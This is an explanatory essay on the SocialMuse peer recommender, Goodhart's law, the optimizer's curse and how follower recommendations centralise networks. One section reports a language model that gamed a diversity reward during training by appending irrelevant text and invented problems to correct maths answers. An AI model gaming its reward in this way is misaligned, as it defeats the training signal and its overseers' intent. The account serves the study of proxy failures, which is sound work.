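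The researchers offer a more interesting explanation, that SocialMuse gives more weight to network features as the network grows. For each recommendation, they used SHAP values to find the input that most distinguished the best pair from the others, as in the messages to egos. The share of recommendations where this input was a semantic feature rose at first, peaked at around eight egos, and then fell as it became more often a network feature. This makes sense as a response to redundancy. When few people have taken part, most good ideas are still available, and an ego mainly needs inspiration. Later, it matters more whether the ego's sources differ from everyone else's.

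The timing fits, since network features start to gain influence shortly before the Gini coefficients diverge. But a network feature can dominate a recommendation without favouring a less popular alter, and the researchers say only that the shift may partly explain the more even follower counts. It is a separate question whether spreading followers out helps SocialMuse or is a by-product.

The individual features give mixed support to the redundancy explanation. As it would lead us to expect, predictions were lower when the egos formed tight clusters around the same alters and when an ego's neighbours in the overlap network had many links of their own. But predictions were higher for egos with a high PageRank, a centrality measure that tends to be high for people who share alters with many others.

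One possible reason is that PageRank scores add up to 1 across a network. The average is 0.20 with five egos and 0.06 with eighteen, so a high score may partly indicate that an ego arrived early, when new ideas were easy to find. If so, the model may be using PageRank as a proxy for network size. That would be harmless when predicting scores but could cause problems when choosing between pairs, because network size is then fixed and a higher PageRank would tend to mean more overlap with other egos.

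### Did spreading people out improve their ideas?

The researchers think the more even networks may partly explain the better ideas. Treated egos had less overlap in their sources, but many still followed the best alters, so they may have avoided redundancy without losing much inspiration. The trial can't confirm this because it randomised the recommendations, which could have changed people's ideas in several ways, and did not vary the evenness of the network separately.

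The earlier experiments make the explanation more plausible. In the 2021 experiment, Baten and colleagues compared pairs of egos who shared no alters, one alter or both. The more alters two egos shared, the more similar their ideas were, whether or not they could see the alters' gender and race. This is clearer evidence of redundancy than the 2019 experiment provided, although in both experiments like-minded egos may have chosen the same alters.

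The 2022 experiment comes closer to testing the effect of spreading people out. Baten and colleagues showed different groups of egos different follower counts for the same six alters. One group saw the true counts, and another saw the counts of the top two alters swapped with those of the middle two, so that good but less popular alters appeared most popular. A third saw the whole ranking reversed. The swap partly spread the egos out, which reduced redundancy and improved their ideas. The full reversal led to worse results because it sent egos to poor sources.

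SocialMuse's networks resemble the successful middle case in that they are more even than the control networks but not equal. The resemblance is limited, because a Gini coefficient doesn't identify which alters gained followers. The same fall of 0.07 could come from sending egos to the second-best alters or to the worst ones.

### Recommended alters seemed more novel

Novelty ratings were 0.042 points higher for recommended alters, against an average of 3.18 out of 5 without a recommendation. The researchers conclude that the recommendation itself made the ideas seem more novel.

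This is plausible, and Baten and colleagues had already found in 2022 that displayed follower counts affected how people judged an alter's ideas. But SocialMuse takes into account how far an alter's ideas are from the ego's own, so another possible explanation is that it recommends alters whose ideas really are newer to that ego. The analysis adjusted for the idea, the alter and how generous each ego was overall, but not for the match between ego and alter. To separate the two explanations, a designer could show some egos a randomly chosen recommendation and see whether their ratings rise by the same amount.

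The effect is too small to matter much for any single rating, but a small boost could compound on a platform where ratings determine who gets recommended next.

### Limits and later work

SocialMuse uses myopic optimisation, meaning that it maximises one ego's predicted score in the next round only. It doesn't consider whether a recommendation will make things harder for the next ego or leave the network in a worse state two rounds later. The researchers chose this approach partly because people's choices keep changing the network, and a model that optimises one round at a time can adapt to those changes. They also point out that nobody knows how to calculate the best overall network for creativity, so they can't say how close SocialMuse came to it.

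Checking every option is feasible for fifteen pairs but not for a large platform, since a site with a million members has about 500 billion possible pairs. The researchers expect such a site to first select a small set of candidates and then rank them, as most large recommenders do. The features would also need to change. A site for photographers would have to compare images rather than text, and most sites would need network features that work without a clear division into egos and alters.

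Egos competed for novelty against people whose ideas they never saw. The researchers defend this artificial setup by arguing that the same often happens in real life, because a researcher rarely knows everything others have tried. This seems right for large fields, but less so for a small team whose members hear each other's ideas every week.

They also warn that a badly designed peer recommender could spread bias, misuse private information or influence people without their knowledge, and they call for choosing inputs carefully and getting proper consent. Their own use of gender as an input deserves this scrutiny. It might widen people's sources of inspiration, but it also lets a person's gender affect whether the system recommends them. A designer could retrain the model without gender and check whether it becomes less accurate.

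The SocialMuse paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. The research group's *Publications* page lists it as a 2024 preprint under a slightly different title, as does the entry for *Raiyan Abdul Baten* in DBLP, a database of computer science papers, as updated in March 2026. The three experiments that supplied the training data were all published in journals.

It also appears that neither this group nor any other has replicated the trial. Bangash and colleagues reused some of its data, but only to test automatic scoring. In Ahmed and Baten's simulation, the concepts that two people reached overlapped more when they shared a source, by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulation has no recommender, and the people in it can't change whom they follow.

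## Checking that a higher predicted score means more creativity

In the SocialMuse trial, recommending the pair of alters with the highest predicted score led to more new ideas. The trial tested this only with five household objects, groups of 18 egos, and alters who had no reason to care whether anyone followed them. A designer who applies the method to research ideas, on a site where people benefit from having followers, needs to check again that a higher predicted score brings better ideas.

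### Four varieties of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If a prediction equals the true value plus a random error, the pair of alters with the highest prediction probably has both a high true value and an error that raises its score. For example, two alters may look inspiring because their followers in the training data happened to perform unusually well. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild, since the highest-scoring pair is still likely to be better than average.

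Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Suppose egos in the training data wrote more new ideas when their alters thought somewhat differently from them. A recommender that maximises this difference may choose alters whose ideas make no sense to the ego. Decision trees like SocialMuse's can't extrapolate, so they score these alters as highly as the most different alters in the training data, even if these alters don't help the ego write new ideas.

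Causal Goodhart arises when the designer's actions change the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they alter the wind. A little-known researcher may be a good source of inspiration partly because few students draw on them, which stops being true once the site has recommended them to 300 students. SocialMuse limits this problem by updating its network after every ego. A site that refreshed its predictions once a night could send a whole day's users to the same person. Designers can also raise the proxy directly, for instance with a flashing "Add another idea" button that increases the number of ideas without inspiring anyone.

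Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people game the predicted score for their own ends. Researchers gain followers, and perhaps citations and jobs, when the system recommends them. If they learn that it favours ideas far from everyone else's, some will post odd but useless ideas to rise in the rankings. SocialMuse would be vulnerable to this because its inputs include the variety of the alters' ideas and their distance from the ego's. The trial couldn't reveal the problem because its alters gained nothing from having followers.

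A few such people can do a lot of damage, because a recommender picks from the top of the ranking. Suppose 990 honest researchers have scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best is about 1 point above average. Ten others, equally good on average, each add 1.5 points to their scores by posting oddities. These ten will usually fill most of the first ten places, although they are only 1% of the site.

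Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the incentive comes from the people who set the target. The name refers to a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A site that awards badges for new ideas would likewise encourage users to split one idea into several or rush to answer first.

### What the best of fifteen predictions delivers

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest of these problems to quantify. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be too high.

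Here is an illustrative example with figures that do not come from SocialMuse. An ego can follow any of 15 pairs of alters. The pairs' true values, in extra new ideas compared with the average pair, have a standard deviation of σ<sub>v</sub> = 0.3. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of σ<sub>e</sub> = 0.5. If true values and errors are all normally distributed and independent of one another, then

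$$\text{promised} = 1.736\,\sqrt{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad\qquad \text{delivered} = \text{promised} \times \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where 1.736 is the expected maximum of 15 draws from a standard normal distribution. The predictions have a variance of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 and therefore a standard deviation of 0.583, so the top pick promises 1.736 × 0.583 = 1.01 extra ideas. But only 0.09 of the 0.34, or 26%, reflects real differences between pairs. The top pick therefore delivers 26% of what it promises, or 0.27 extra ideas.

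The gain is still worth having, but it would be a mistake to report it as one idea per round. A random pick would produce no gain on average, and a perfect model would produce a gain of 1.736 × 0.3 = 0.52, so the recommender achieves about half of what is possible.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Promised | Delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (perfect model) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
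| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.81 | 0.15 |

As the errors grow, the predicted gain rises while the real gain falls, so a designer who compared two models by their predicted gains would prefer the worse one. Searching more candidates also widens the gap between predicted and real gain. With 30 options and errors of 0.5, the top pick has a predicted gain of 1.19 and a real gain of 0.32.

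The independence assumption is false for pairs of alters, because each pair shares an alter with eight of the other fourteen. If each alter instead contributes separately to a pair's value and to its error, the pair with the highest predicted score combines the two of the six alters with the highest predicted contributions, and 1.736 falls to about 1.35. The top pick's predicted value is then 0.79 and its actual value is 0.21, which is still 26% of the prediction.

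Disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but not very fast. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper revises a simulation with three options. When the options were equally good, the expected disappointment was 0.85. When their true values were 1.0 apart, people would choose the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment was still 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first published.

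Unequal errors are more serious because they can change which pair ranks first. Suppose the model predicts +0.4 for a familiar pair, with an error of 0.1, and +0.8 for an unusual pair, with an error of 0.8. After scaling each prediction by the share of its variance that is real, as in the formula, the familiar pair scores 0.36 and the unusual one 0.10. A recommender that uses the raw predictions would pick the unusual pair instead. This scaling is a simple case of the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler propose. Many machine-learning models already make cautious predictions, so their top picks may fall short of their predictions by less than in this example, and a designer has to measure the shortfall.

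The winner's curse also affects the designer's own experiments. If a team tests ten versions of a recommender and launches the one with the largest measured gain, that gain is probably an overestimate. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a similar correction for experiments. The correction depends on a well-calibrated assumption about how large real gains tend to be.

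### Accuracy between one person's options

SocialMuse's model had an R-squared of 32.6%, but this figure mixes two kinds of accuracy. An ego's score can be split into a part that is the same whichever pair they follow and a part that depends on the pair:

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{ego}} + b_{\text{ego, pair}}$$

The recommender compares pairs for one ego at a time, so *a* cancels out and only the predictions of *b* affect the choice. Suppose *a* and *b* are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.3. A model that perfectly predicts only *a* has an R-squared of 98%, yet its recommendations are no better than random. The best pair is always recommended by a model that perfectly predicts only *b*, although its R-squared is 2%.

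Network size belongs to *a*. It strongly predicts the score, but the recommender can't change it. The drop of 0.13 ideas for each additional ego in the trial gives a standard deviation of about 0.67 ideas over positions 1 to 18, more than twice the spread between pairs in the example above. The variety of an ego's own earlier ideas also belongs to *a*. When Baten and colleagues trained a model on semantic features alone, three of its five most influential inputs measured this variety. So even in that model, part of the 10.8% R-squared doesn't help in choosing alters.

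A better measure is decision loss. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026), which studies how a company should choose items for its customers, defines it as how far the chosen set's value is expected to fall short of the best possible set's value. In the example with 15 pairs, decision loss is 0.52 − 0.27 = 0.25 ideas per round. We can't calculate it directly for real egos, because each ego follows only one pair in a round and the outcomes of the other 14 are unknown.

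*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), a paper on film recommendation, points out that a recommendation is worthless to a user if it doesn't change what they choose. If students already follow the best pair, even perfect predictions add nothing. Accuracy is therefore most useful when comparing the pair the system would recommend with the pair the student would otherwise pick.

### Chosen alters and assigned alters

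The 360 egos in the training data chose or kept their own alters, and egos who choose a given alter may differ from those who don't. Suppose half the egos are diligent and write four new ideas whomever they follow, while the others write two. Alter 5 has long, demanding lists, so 80% of the diligent egos follow this alter but only 20% of the others do. The followers then average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 new ideas, and everyone else averages 2.4. Following alter 5 therefore appears to add 1.2 ideas, even though it has no effect.

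This is confounding, because diligence affects both the choice of alter and the score. A model trained on such data would recommend alter 5 to everyone, and it would pass an ordinary test on held-out egos because those egos chose their alters in the same way. Inputs that describe the ego help only if they capture the confounder. SocialMuse includes the variety of each ego's earlier ideas, which probably reflects some of the ego's diligence, but it has no direct measure of effort or curiosity.

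Conversely, egos who are stuck may look for unusual alters because they need help, which would make unusual alters look worse than they are.

The randomised trial is good evidence that SocialMuse's predictions were not entirely due to confounding. But it randomised whether people were offered a recommendation, not which pair of alters was recommended, so it can't show that the model's top-ranked pair was better than its seventh.

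The 2019 experiment offers an easy extra check. Baten and colleagues trained the model without the egos who had to keep their original alters. A designer could test how well the model predicts these egos' scores, since their own choice of alters could not affect the result. Every alter in those networks kept the same number of followers, so the check would reveal little about the effects of popularity. To measure those effects, a designer needs to assign alters at random in varied patterns.

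### A diversity reward that a language model exploited

Optimisers can also exploit a proxy without anyone intending it, as in a documented case involving a reward for variety. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models to give answers that were both good and varied. The model wrote several responses to each question, and software turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The diversity score was the determinant of the table of similarities between the responses. For two responses with similarity *s*, this is 1 − *s*², so near-copies score close to 0 and unrelated responses close to 1.

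On school mathematics problems, the researchers first combined this diversity score with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised the diversity score. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated exam question about powers of 5.

Chen and colleagues tried to repair the reward by multiplying the diversity score by the response's similarity to the question, but the model still exploited the new reward. After correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it invented and solved a problem about the same man's dog. The exploit disappeared only when the researchers replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that judged the whole response.

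A creativity recommender might have a similar problem if it requires one appropriate idea and then rewards distinct ones. Users, or a writing assistant working for them, could supply one appropriate idea and pad the list with strange ones. The failed repair suggests that checking whether each idea is on topic might not be enough, so a judge has to assess everything that earns credit.

The choice of diversity measure also mattered. When the researchers asked models to recommend a city to visit, a model trained without a diversity reward named Tokyo 97 times out of 100. Rewarding the average distance between responses produced only four cities, and 85 of the 100 answers were New Orleans or Asheville, because two clusters far apart are enough for a high average. Rewarding the determinant instead produced eleven cities. Azad and Baten's diversity ratio also averages over pairs of ideas, so it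 may also give a high score to ideas that fall into two distant clusters.

### Pushing a proxy harder

Chen and colleagues also varied how strongly the training favoured diversity over quality. On a general instruction-following task, a moderate increase raised one measure of varied wording from 0.69 to 0.83, while the average quality score barely changed, from 6.56 to 6.72. A much larger increase raised the wording measure to 0.96 but cut the quality score to 3.44. A designer who tested only the moderate setting would have missed this drop in quality.

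Companies run into the same problem with simpler proxies. *When Proxy Metrics Break* (2026), by Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, discusses product experiments. At Spotify, the number of songs that users like can serve as a proxy for whether they stay with the service. Schultzberg recalls a team whose changes raised a proxy by 20% while the long-term measure barely moved. No data has been published for this anecdote, but the explanation is convincing. An increase in likes is a sign of value if it comes from better music, but not much of one if it comes from a bigger like button. Schultzberg accepts that maximising a proxy would work if the proxy carried essentially all of the effect on the real goal at every level, but product teams can rarely establish this.

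Even a small reward for an intermediate step can lead an agent to neglect its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple model in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. If the agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal and can do so once every 50 steps, it averages 2 points per step. If it also earns 5 points for every step in the intermediate state, it earns the most by staying there forever. Following varied people is also a means to better ideas, so a bonus for varied sources could lead a recommender to supply variety and neglect the ideas. The theorem covers a deliberately extreme case and doesn't show how common the problem is.

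### When maximising a proxy ends badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of a system that maximises a proxy counting only some of the attributes people care about. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising indefinitely. If the system settles at the proxy's maximum, every uncounted attribute must be at its minimum, because otherwise the system could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute.

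Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with low revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly.

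| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true value rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. This is the true value added by a small increase in an attribute, divided by the amount of the limited resource that the increase uses. In this example it is 1/(2*s*) for an attribute at level *s*. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so moving resources to the counted attributes raises the true value. Halfway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and moving more resources lowers the true value.

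The model also includes cases where maximising the proxy helps. If the system leaves every uncounted attribute unchanged and the proxy weighs the counted ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Small steps also help if the proxy counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the system wastes nothing. People can then keep improving the outcome by changing the proxy as the sensitivities change, or they can stop.

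Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. The main condition, compactness, roughly means that changing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. At least one attribute that the proxy leaves out must also be able to fall far enough.

The philosopher Sven Neth objects to this account in a recent reply, *Against Proxy Optimization*, arguing that the lower limits can prevent harm. If the site in the example had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, its true value would have risen from 12 to 14.1. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail under such measures too.

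Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some uncounted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible outcome in which that attribute reaches its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they are today. This condition is an improvement because a designer can apply it to a particular case. On a site for research ideas, feasibility is a good candidate for the uncounted attribute, because some of today's ideas are feasible and a site full of new ideas that nobody could carry out would be worse than the present one. Maximising the count without limit would therefore eventually make the site worse than it is now.

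But SocialMuse is far from maximising without limit. It chooses among 15 pairs, and people can ignore it. In the trial, the measures it didn't maximise also rose, so there was no sign that it had passed the turning point. A site that searched millions of users and retrained its model every week would optimise much harder. We can't tell from the theory when trouble would begin, because Neth's results, like the original ones, concern the long run.

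Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when the true value starts to fall. This requires knowing whether it is rising or falling, though not its exact level, and Neth admits that delayed effects and outside events can make the direction hard to tell. For a creativity recommender, periodic ratings by outside experts are probably the best available guide.

### Tests before a launch

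A designer should decide on the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing any results, then run these tests in order, since the early ones require fewer resources.

1. Train the model once with all its inputs and once with only those that are the same for every option, such as network size. Stop if the full model is no better at predicting new people's scores, because it then has no demonstrated ability to choose between alters.

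2. In a pilot, assign people to alters at random and compare predicted differences between options with actual differences. Stop if higher predictions do not go with higher scores. If an extra predicted idea delivers only a quarter of an idea, scale the predictions down and check whether the remaining gain is worthwhile.

3. Give some users the system's top pick and others a random pick, with the same message. Stop if the top picks do not win by the chosen margin. A trial as precise as SocialMuse's, with a standard error of 0.10, would detect a true gain of 0.27 ideas about three times in four, so a small pilot could easily miss it.

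4. Ask outside raters who don't know which group the ideas came from to judge novelty and appropriateness, with the same number of ideas per person. Stop if the count goes up and the ratings do not, or if the share of unusable ideas grows.

5. Vary the strength of the optimisation by giving some users the top pick and others a random choice from the top five. Stop if the top pick produces higher counts but lower ratings, which would suggest that the system has passed the turning point.

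6. Pay testers to win recommendations or raise their counts without having better ideas. Stop if they succeed with little effort, for example by posting oddities or splitting ideas.

7. Release the system to most users and keep a random group on the old version for several weeks. Spotify often holds back 10% in this way, according to Schultzberg. Stop the release if the count stays high while the advantage in expert ratings disappears.

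## How recommendations centralise or decentralise a network

SocialMuse made follower counts more even, but most evidence from real platforms suggests that recommenders make them less even. The effect depends on which candidates a recommender draws from, how it ranks them, whom users choose to follow, and how the new links affect the next round of recommendations.

### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

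Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" feature on 30 July 2010 and rolled it out to all users within about a week. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after. New links rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. They compared totals rather than counting clicks on recommendations because some people who click would have followed the account anyway, and others see a recommendation and follow the account later without clicking.

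Accounts of all sizes gained followers faster than before, but the rate rose most for the biggest accounts. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers added new ones about 50% faster, while those with fewer than 10,000 added them about 15% faster. The share of new links that went to accounts with 10,000 followers or fewer fell from 75% to 71%.

There was no control group, but the jump coincided with the launch. Twitter released no other major product at the time, so the recommender probably had an effect, at least in the short term. Its effect over several years is harder to determine. Su and colleagues point out that some of the new links would have formed later anyway, and that without a recommender, users might have turned to published lists of accounts to follow, which could have favoured famous people even more.

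### Why friend-of-friend recommendations track popularity

Twitter's system drew many of its candidates from friends of friends, meaning the people followed by those whom a user already follows. Su and colleagues analysed a simple version that picks one of the user's follows at random, then picks one of that person's follows at random and recommends whoever it reaches. If person *j* has *d<sub>j</sub>* followers and the network has *F* follows in total, the chance of recommending *j* is approximately

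$$P(\text{recommend } j) \approx \frac{d_j}{F}$$

The proof treats each follow as an arrow from the follower to the person followed. It fixes how many arrows leave and reach each person, and assumes that outgoing ends are paired with incoming ends at random. The second step of the walk travels along one arrow, which is equally likely to end at any of the *F* incoming ends. Since *d<sub>j</sub>* of these belong to *j*, the walk reaches *j* with probability *d<sub>j</sub>*/*F*, whoever it passed through on the way.

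The exact formula multiplies this by a correction, because random joining occasionally makes people follow themselves. If the user receiving the recommendation has *d<sub>i</sub>* followers and follows *k<sub>i</sub>* people, then for anyone other than that user

$$P(\text{recommend } j) = \frac{d_j}{F}\left(1 - \frac{d_i/k_i}{F-1}\right)$$

For a user with 200 followers and 100 follows in a network of a million follows, the correction is about two parts in a million.

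Suppose a research site has 10,000 users and a million follows, and it shows each user one recommended account. If it recommends accounts in proportion to their follower counts, each account gets an average of one recommendation per 100 followers. A professor with 5,000 followers will then appear in about 50 recommendations, and a student with 50 followers will appear in 0.5 on average.

Real networks have clusters that the random model lacks, so the researchers checked the result against a week of Twitter's recommendations from October 2015. Recommendations per follower varied by no more than a factor of two across accounts ranging from a handful of followers to more than ten million. The biggest accounts received fewer per follower, probably because Twitter had adjusted its system to show more variety.

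### Slow natural growth and ready acceptance

Proportional recommendations would not by themselves make follower counts more unequal. If everyone's count grows by 1%, the Gini coefficient stays the same. They had this effect on Twitter because larger accounts naturally grew by a smaller percentage than smaller ones. Before the launch, accounts with over a million followers grew by about 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3%.

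One likely reason is that the followers of famous accounts had overlapping audiences. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million followers of followers, or 1,000 for each follower. An account with a million followers had only about ten million, or ten for each follower, so it had few new people to reach relative to its size.

If an account with *x* followers naturally gains *g*(*x*) followers a day and the recommender adds *cx*, its growth speeds up by a factor of

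$$1 + \frac{c\,x}{g(x)}$$

This factor is larger for popular accounts whenever the natural growth rate, *g*(*x*)/*x*, falls with popularity. Suppose the recommender adds 0.05% a day to every account. Growth then rises from 0.1% to 0.15% for the largest accounts, a 50% increase, and from 0.3% to 0.35% for moderately popular ones, a 17% increase.

The largest accounts still grow more slowly in percentage terms, so follower counts among existing accounts may have been getting more even both before and after the launch, but less quickly afterwards. An auditor who looked only at the trend after the launch could conclude that the recommender was decentralising Twitter, when it was making the network more centralised than it would have been without the recommender.

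Users' reactions add to the effect. In the 2015 data, people who saw a recommendation for one of the most popular accounts were more than three times as likely as average to follow it immediately. They may have trusted names they recognised, or the system may have had better information about famous accounts and matched them to users more accurately. Since these figures come from five years after the launch, they can't show how much of the original 50% boost came from users' reactions.

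A company that ranks people by the chance of acceptance is therefore likely to favour those who are already popular, and may also favour people whom the user already knows. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) describes an earlier test of four algorithms on Beehive, an IBM social networking site. Users accepted 59% of recommendations from an algorithm that combined IBM's records of publications, blogs and other sources, 48% from a friend-of-friend algorithm, 40% from one that matched people by both content and social links, and 31% from one that used content alone. But matching by content was the best way to find people whom users didn't already know, who may well be better sources of new ideas.

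### Evidence from IBM and Tumblr

Another IBM study, by Daly, Geyer and Millen in 2010, looked at how four algorithms affected the network itself. It divided users of the company's SocialBlue site into groups of about 600 and showed each group recommendations from only one algorithm. According to Su and colleagues, the friend-of-friend algorithm disproportionately benefited popular users, as on Twitter. This agreement is useful because the IBM study compared groups over the same period, which a before-and-after study can't do.

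The evidence from Tumblr, a blogging site, is more mixed. Its recommender used both friends of friends and users' favourite topics, and about 27% of the recommended links had no friend-of-friend connection. In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) compared follows made shortly after a user saw the recommendation with spontaneous ones. The typical recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the typical blog people found for themselves, so adding topics had not removed the bias towards popularity.

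Yet the recommendations also made similar users' choices more varied. The researchers matched people who had joined within 30 days of each other and whose first few follows were the same, in the same order. They then compared the next follows of those who took a recommendation and those who chose unaided. Across about 25,000 matched groups, the recommended follows covered a wider range of blogs. This may be because Tumblr reshuffled its list each time the page loaded, so similar users saw different suggestions.

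These two results are compatible. Suppose ten similar students choose unaided and six follow the same little-known researcher. With recommendations, they instead follow ten different professors, each of whom already has thousands of followers. The students then share fewer sources, but the site as a whole is more centralised. The Tumblr result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since people who accept recommendations may be more adventurous than those who don't, even if they started with the same follows.

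The study also covers Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but has no data on which links the site's recommender prompted. On both sites, people followed more popular accounts early on and less popular ones later. This suggests that recommendations to newcomers could have an especially strong centralising effect, though neither dataset tests this directly.

### The same signal in different candidate pools

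Changing the posts a recommender can choose from can change who benefits from the same ranking rule. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, simulated 1,000 people who posted, commented and reacted for 30 days. Some feeds drew posts from the whole site, while others reserved up to 60% of their places for posts from accounts the reader followed. The feeds ranked posts either by date or by popularity, measured by counting reactions and comments.

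| Source and order of posts | Gini coefficient of creators' visibility | Posts shown at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole site, newest first | 0.32 | 38.5% |
| Whole site, most popular first | 0.85 | 1.8% |
| Mainly followed accounts, newest first | 0.37 | 93.1% |
| Mainly followed accounts, most popular first | 0.73 | 74.3% |

Ranking by popularity concentrated attention in both feeds, but on different people. In the site-wide feed, who gained attention was largely unrelated to how many connections they had. The simulated people reacted at random, so a post that happened to attract early reactions rose in the ranking and then attracted more. In the feed based on followed accounts, well-connected people had an advantage because their posts were candidates for more readers' feeds. There, ranking by popularity let the best-connected 5% reach up to 40 percentage points more of the population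 than ranking the same posts by date.

The simulation measured who was visible on a fixed network, so nobody gained or lost followers. The difference between the two pools also faded in larger simulations, where each person had more connections and a local ranking resembled the site-wide one. For a peer recommender, the result depends on how it measures popularity. A site that ranks researchers by reactions to their latest ideas might create new stars, whereas one that ranks them by follower count will favour the existing stars in either pool.

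Morini and colleagues also tested collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. It spread attention widely, showing 99.4% of posts and giving a Gini coefficient of 0.26 for creators. The researchers warn against expecting this on real sites, because random reactions and a constant supply of new posts gave the algorithm no lasting popularity to learn from. In follower networks, where popularity does last, collaborative filtering can concentrate attention instead.

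### What happens over repeated rounds

Each accepted recommendation changes the network that the system uses to make its next recommendations. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated this feedback in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, using networks based on a sample of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social site. In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of users received three recommendations of friends of friends and accepted one on average. The software then added the new links and retrained the recommender.

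Inequality in follower counts rose under all four algorithms tested. It rose quickly under collaborative filtering and under SALSA, a random-walk method that formed the basis of Twitter's system. It rose much more slowly under Adamic-Adar, which gives less weight to connections through very popular people, and under random selection from friends of friends. In one network, after five rounds with one of the first two algorithms, the most popular 1% of a group received more than 75% of that group's recommendations.

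These increases can't come from strictly proportional gains, which would leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. The fast algorithms probably raise it because they show only the three highest-ranked candidates. In the mathematical model, a candidate with a slightly lower chance of being recommended still comes up fairly often, but a system that always shows the top three may never recommend that person.

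How users chose from the list made little difference in these simulations. But the choice rules depended only on a candidate's position in the list or on chance, so they couldn't reproduce Twitter users' preference for famous accounts. The model also left out natural growth and unfollowing, both of which affect how quickly a real network changes.

In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Espín-Noboa and colleagues (2022) simulated five algorithms. Follower counts became more unequal under four of them but more equal under the fifth, Node2Vec, which uses random walks to represent each person as a list of numbers, so that people in similar parts of the network have similar lists. Perhaps it recommends popular people less because someone whom everybody follows is not especially similar to any one user. A recommender can therefore use network data without centralising the network, although no field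 study has confirmed this for Node2Vec.

Both sets of simulations also covered the visibility of minority groups. This depends partly on homophily, the tendency to follow people from one's own group. In Fabbri and colleagues' work, a minority with strong homophily received more than its share of recommendations, while a minority that mostly followed the majority received less.

The starting advantage comes from how often members of the minority follow each other. Suppose qualitative researchers make up 10% of a site and half of their follows go to each other, while everyone else follows them in proportion to their numbers. If all users follow equally many people, the minority receives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14% of all follows, and friend-of-friend recommendations then favour it slightly. If the minority instead makes up 30% of the site but sends only 5% of its follows to its own members,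 it receives 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 22.5% of follows, less than its share of users.

Homophily mainly affected how fast the gap grew, and the size of the minority affected how large it became. Ferrara and colleagues found that minorities were especially likely to lose visibility when members of each group tended to follow the other group instead of their own. Following two links from a majority user then often leads back to the majority. These results are hard to test on real platforms. In the 2022 review *Effects of social recommendation*, Horta Ribeiro noted a lack of field measurements of such effects, perhaps because networks also develop group inequalities without a recommender.

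A network can also change in ways that the Gini coefficient does not measure. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) compared two rules for forming connections between simulated people. One rule let people connect with anyone who shared their opinion, while the other let them connect only with friends of friends. The friend-of-friend rule broke the network into many disconnected parts. A research site could split in this way even if the follower counts in each part remained fairly equal.

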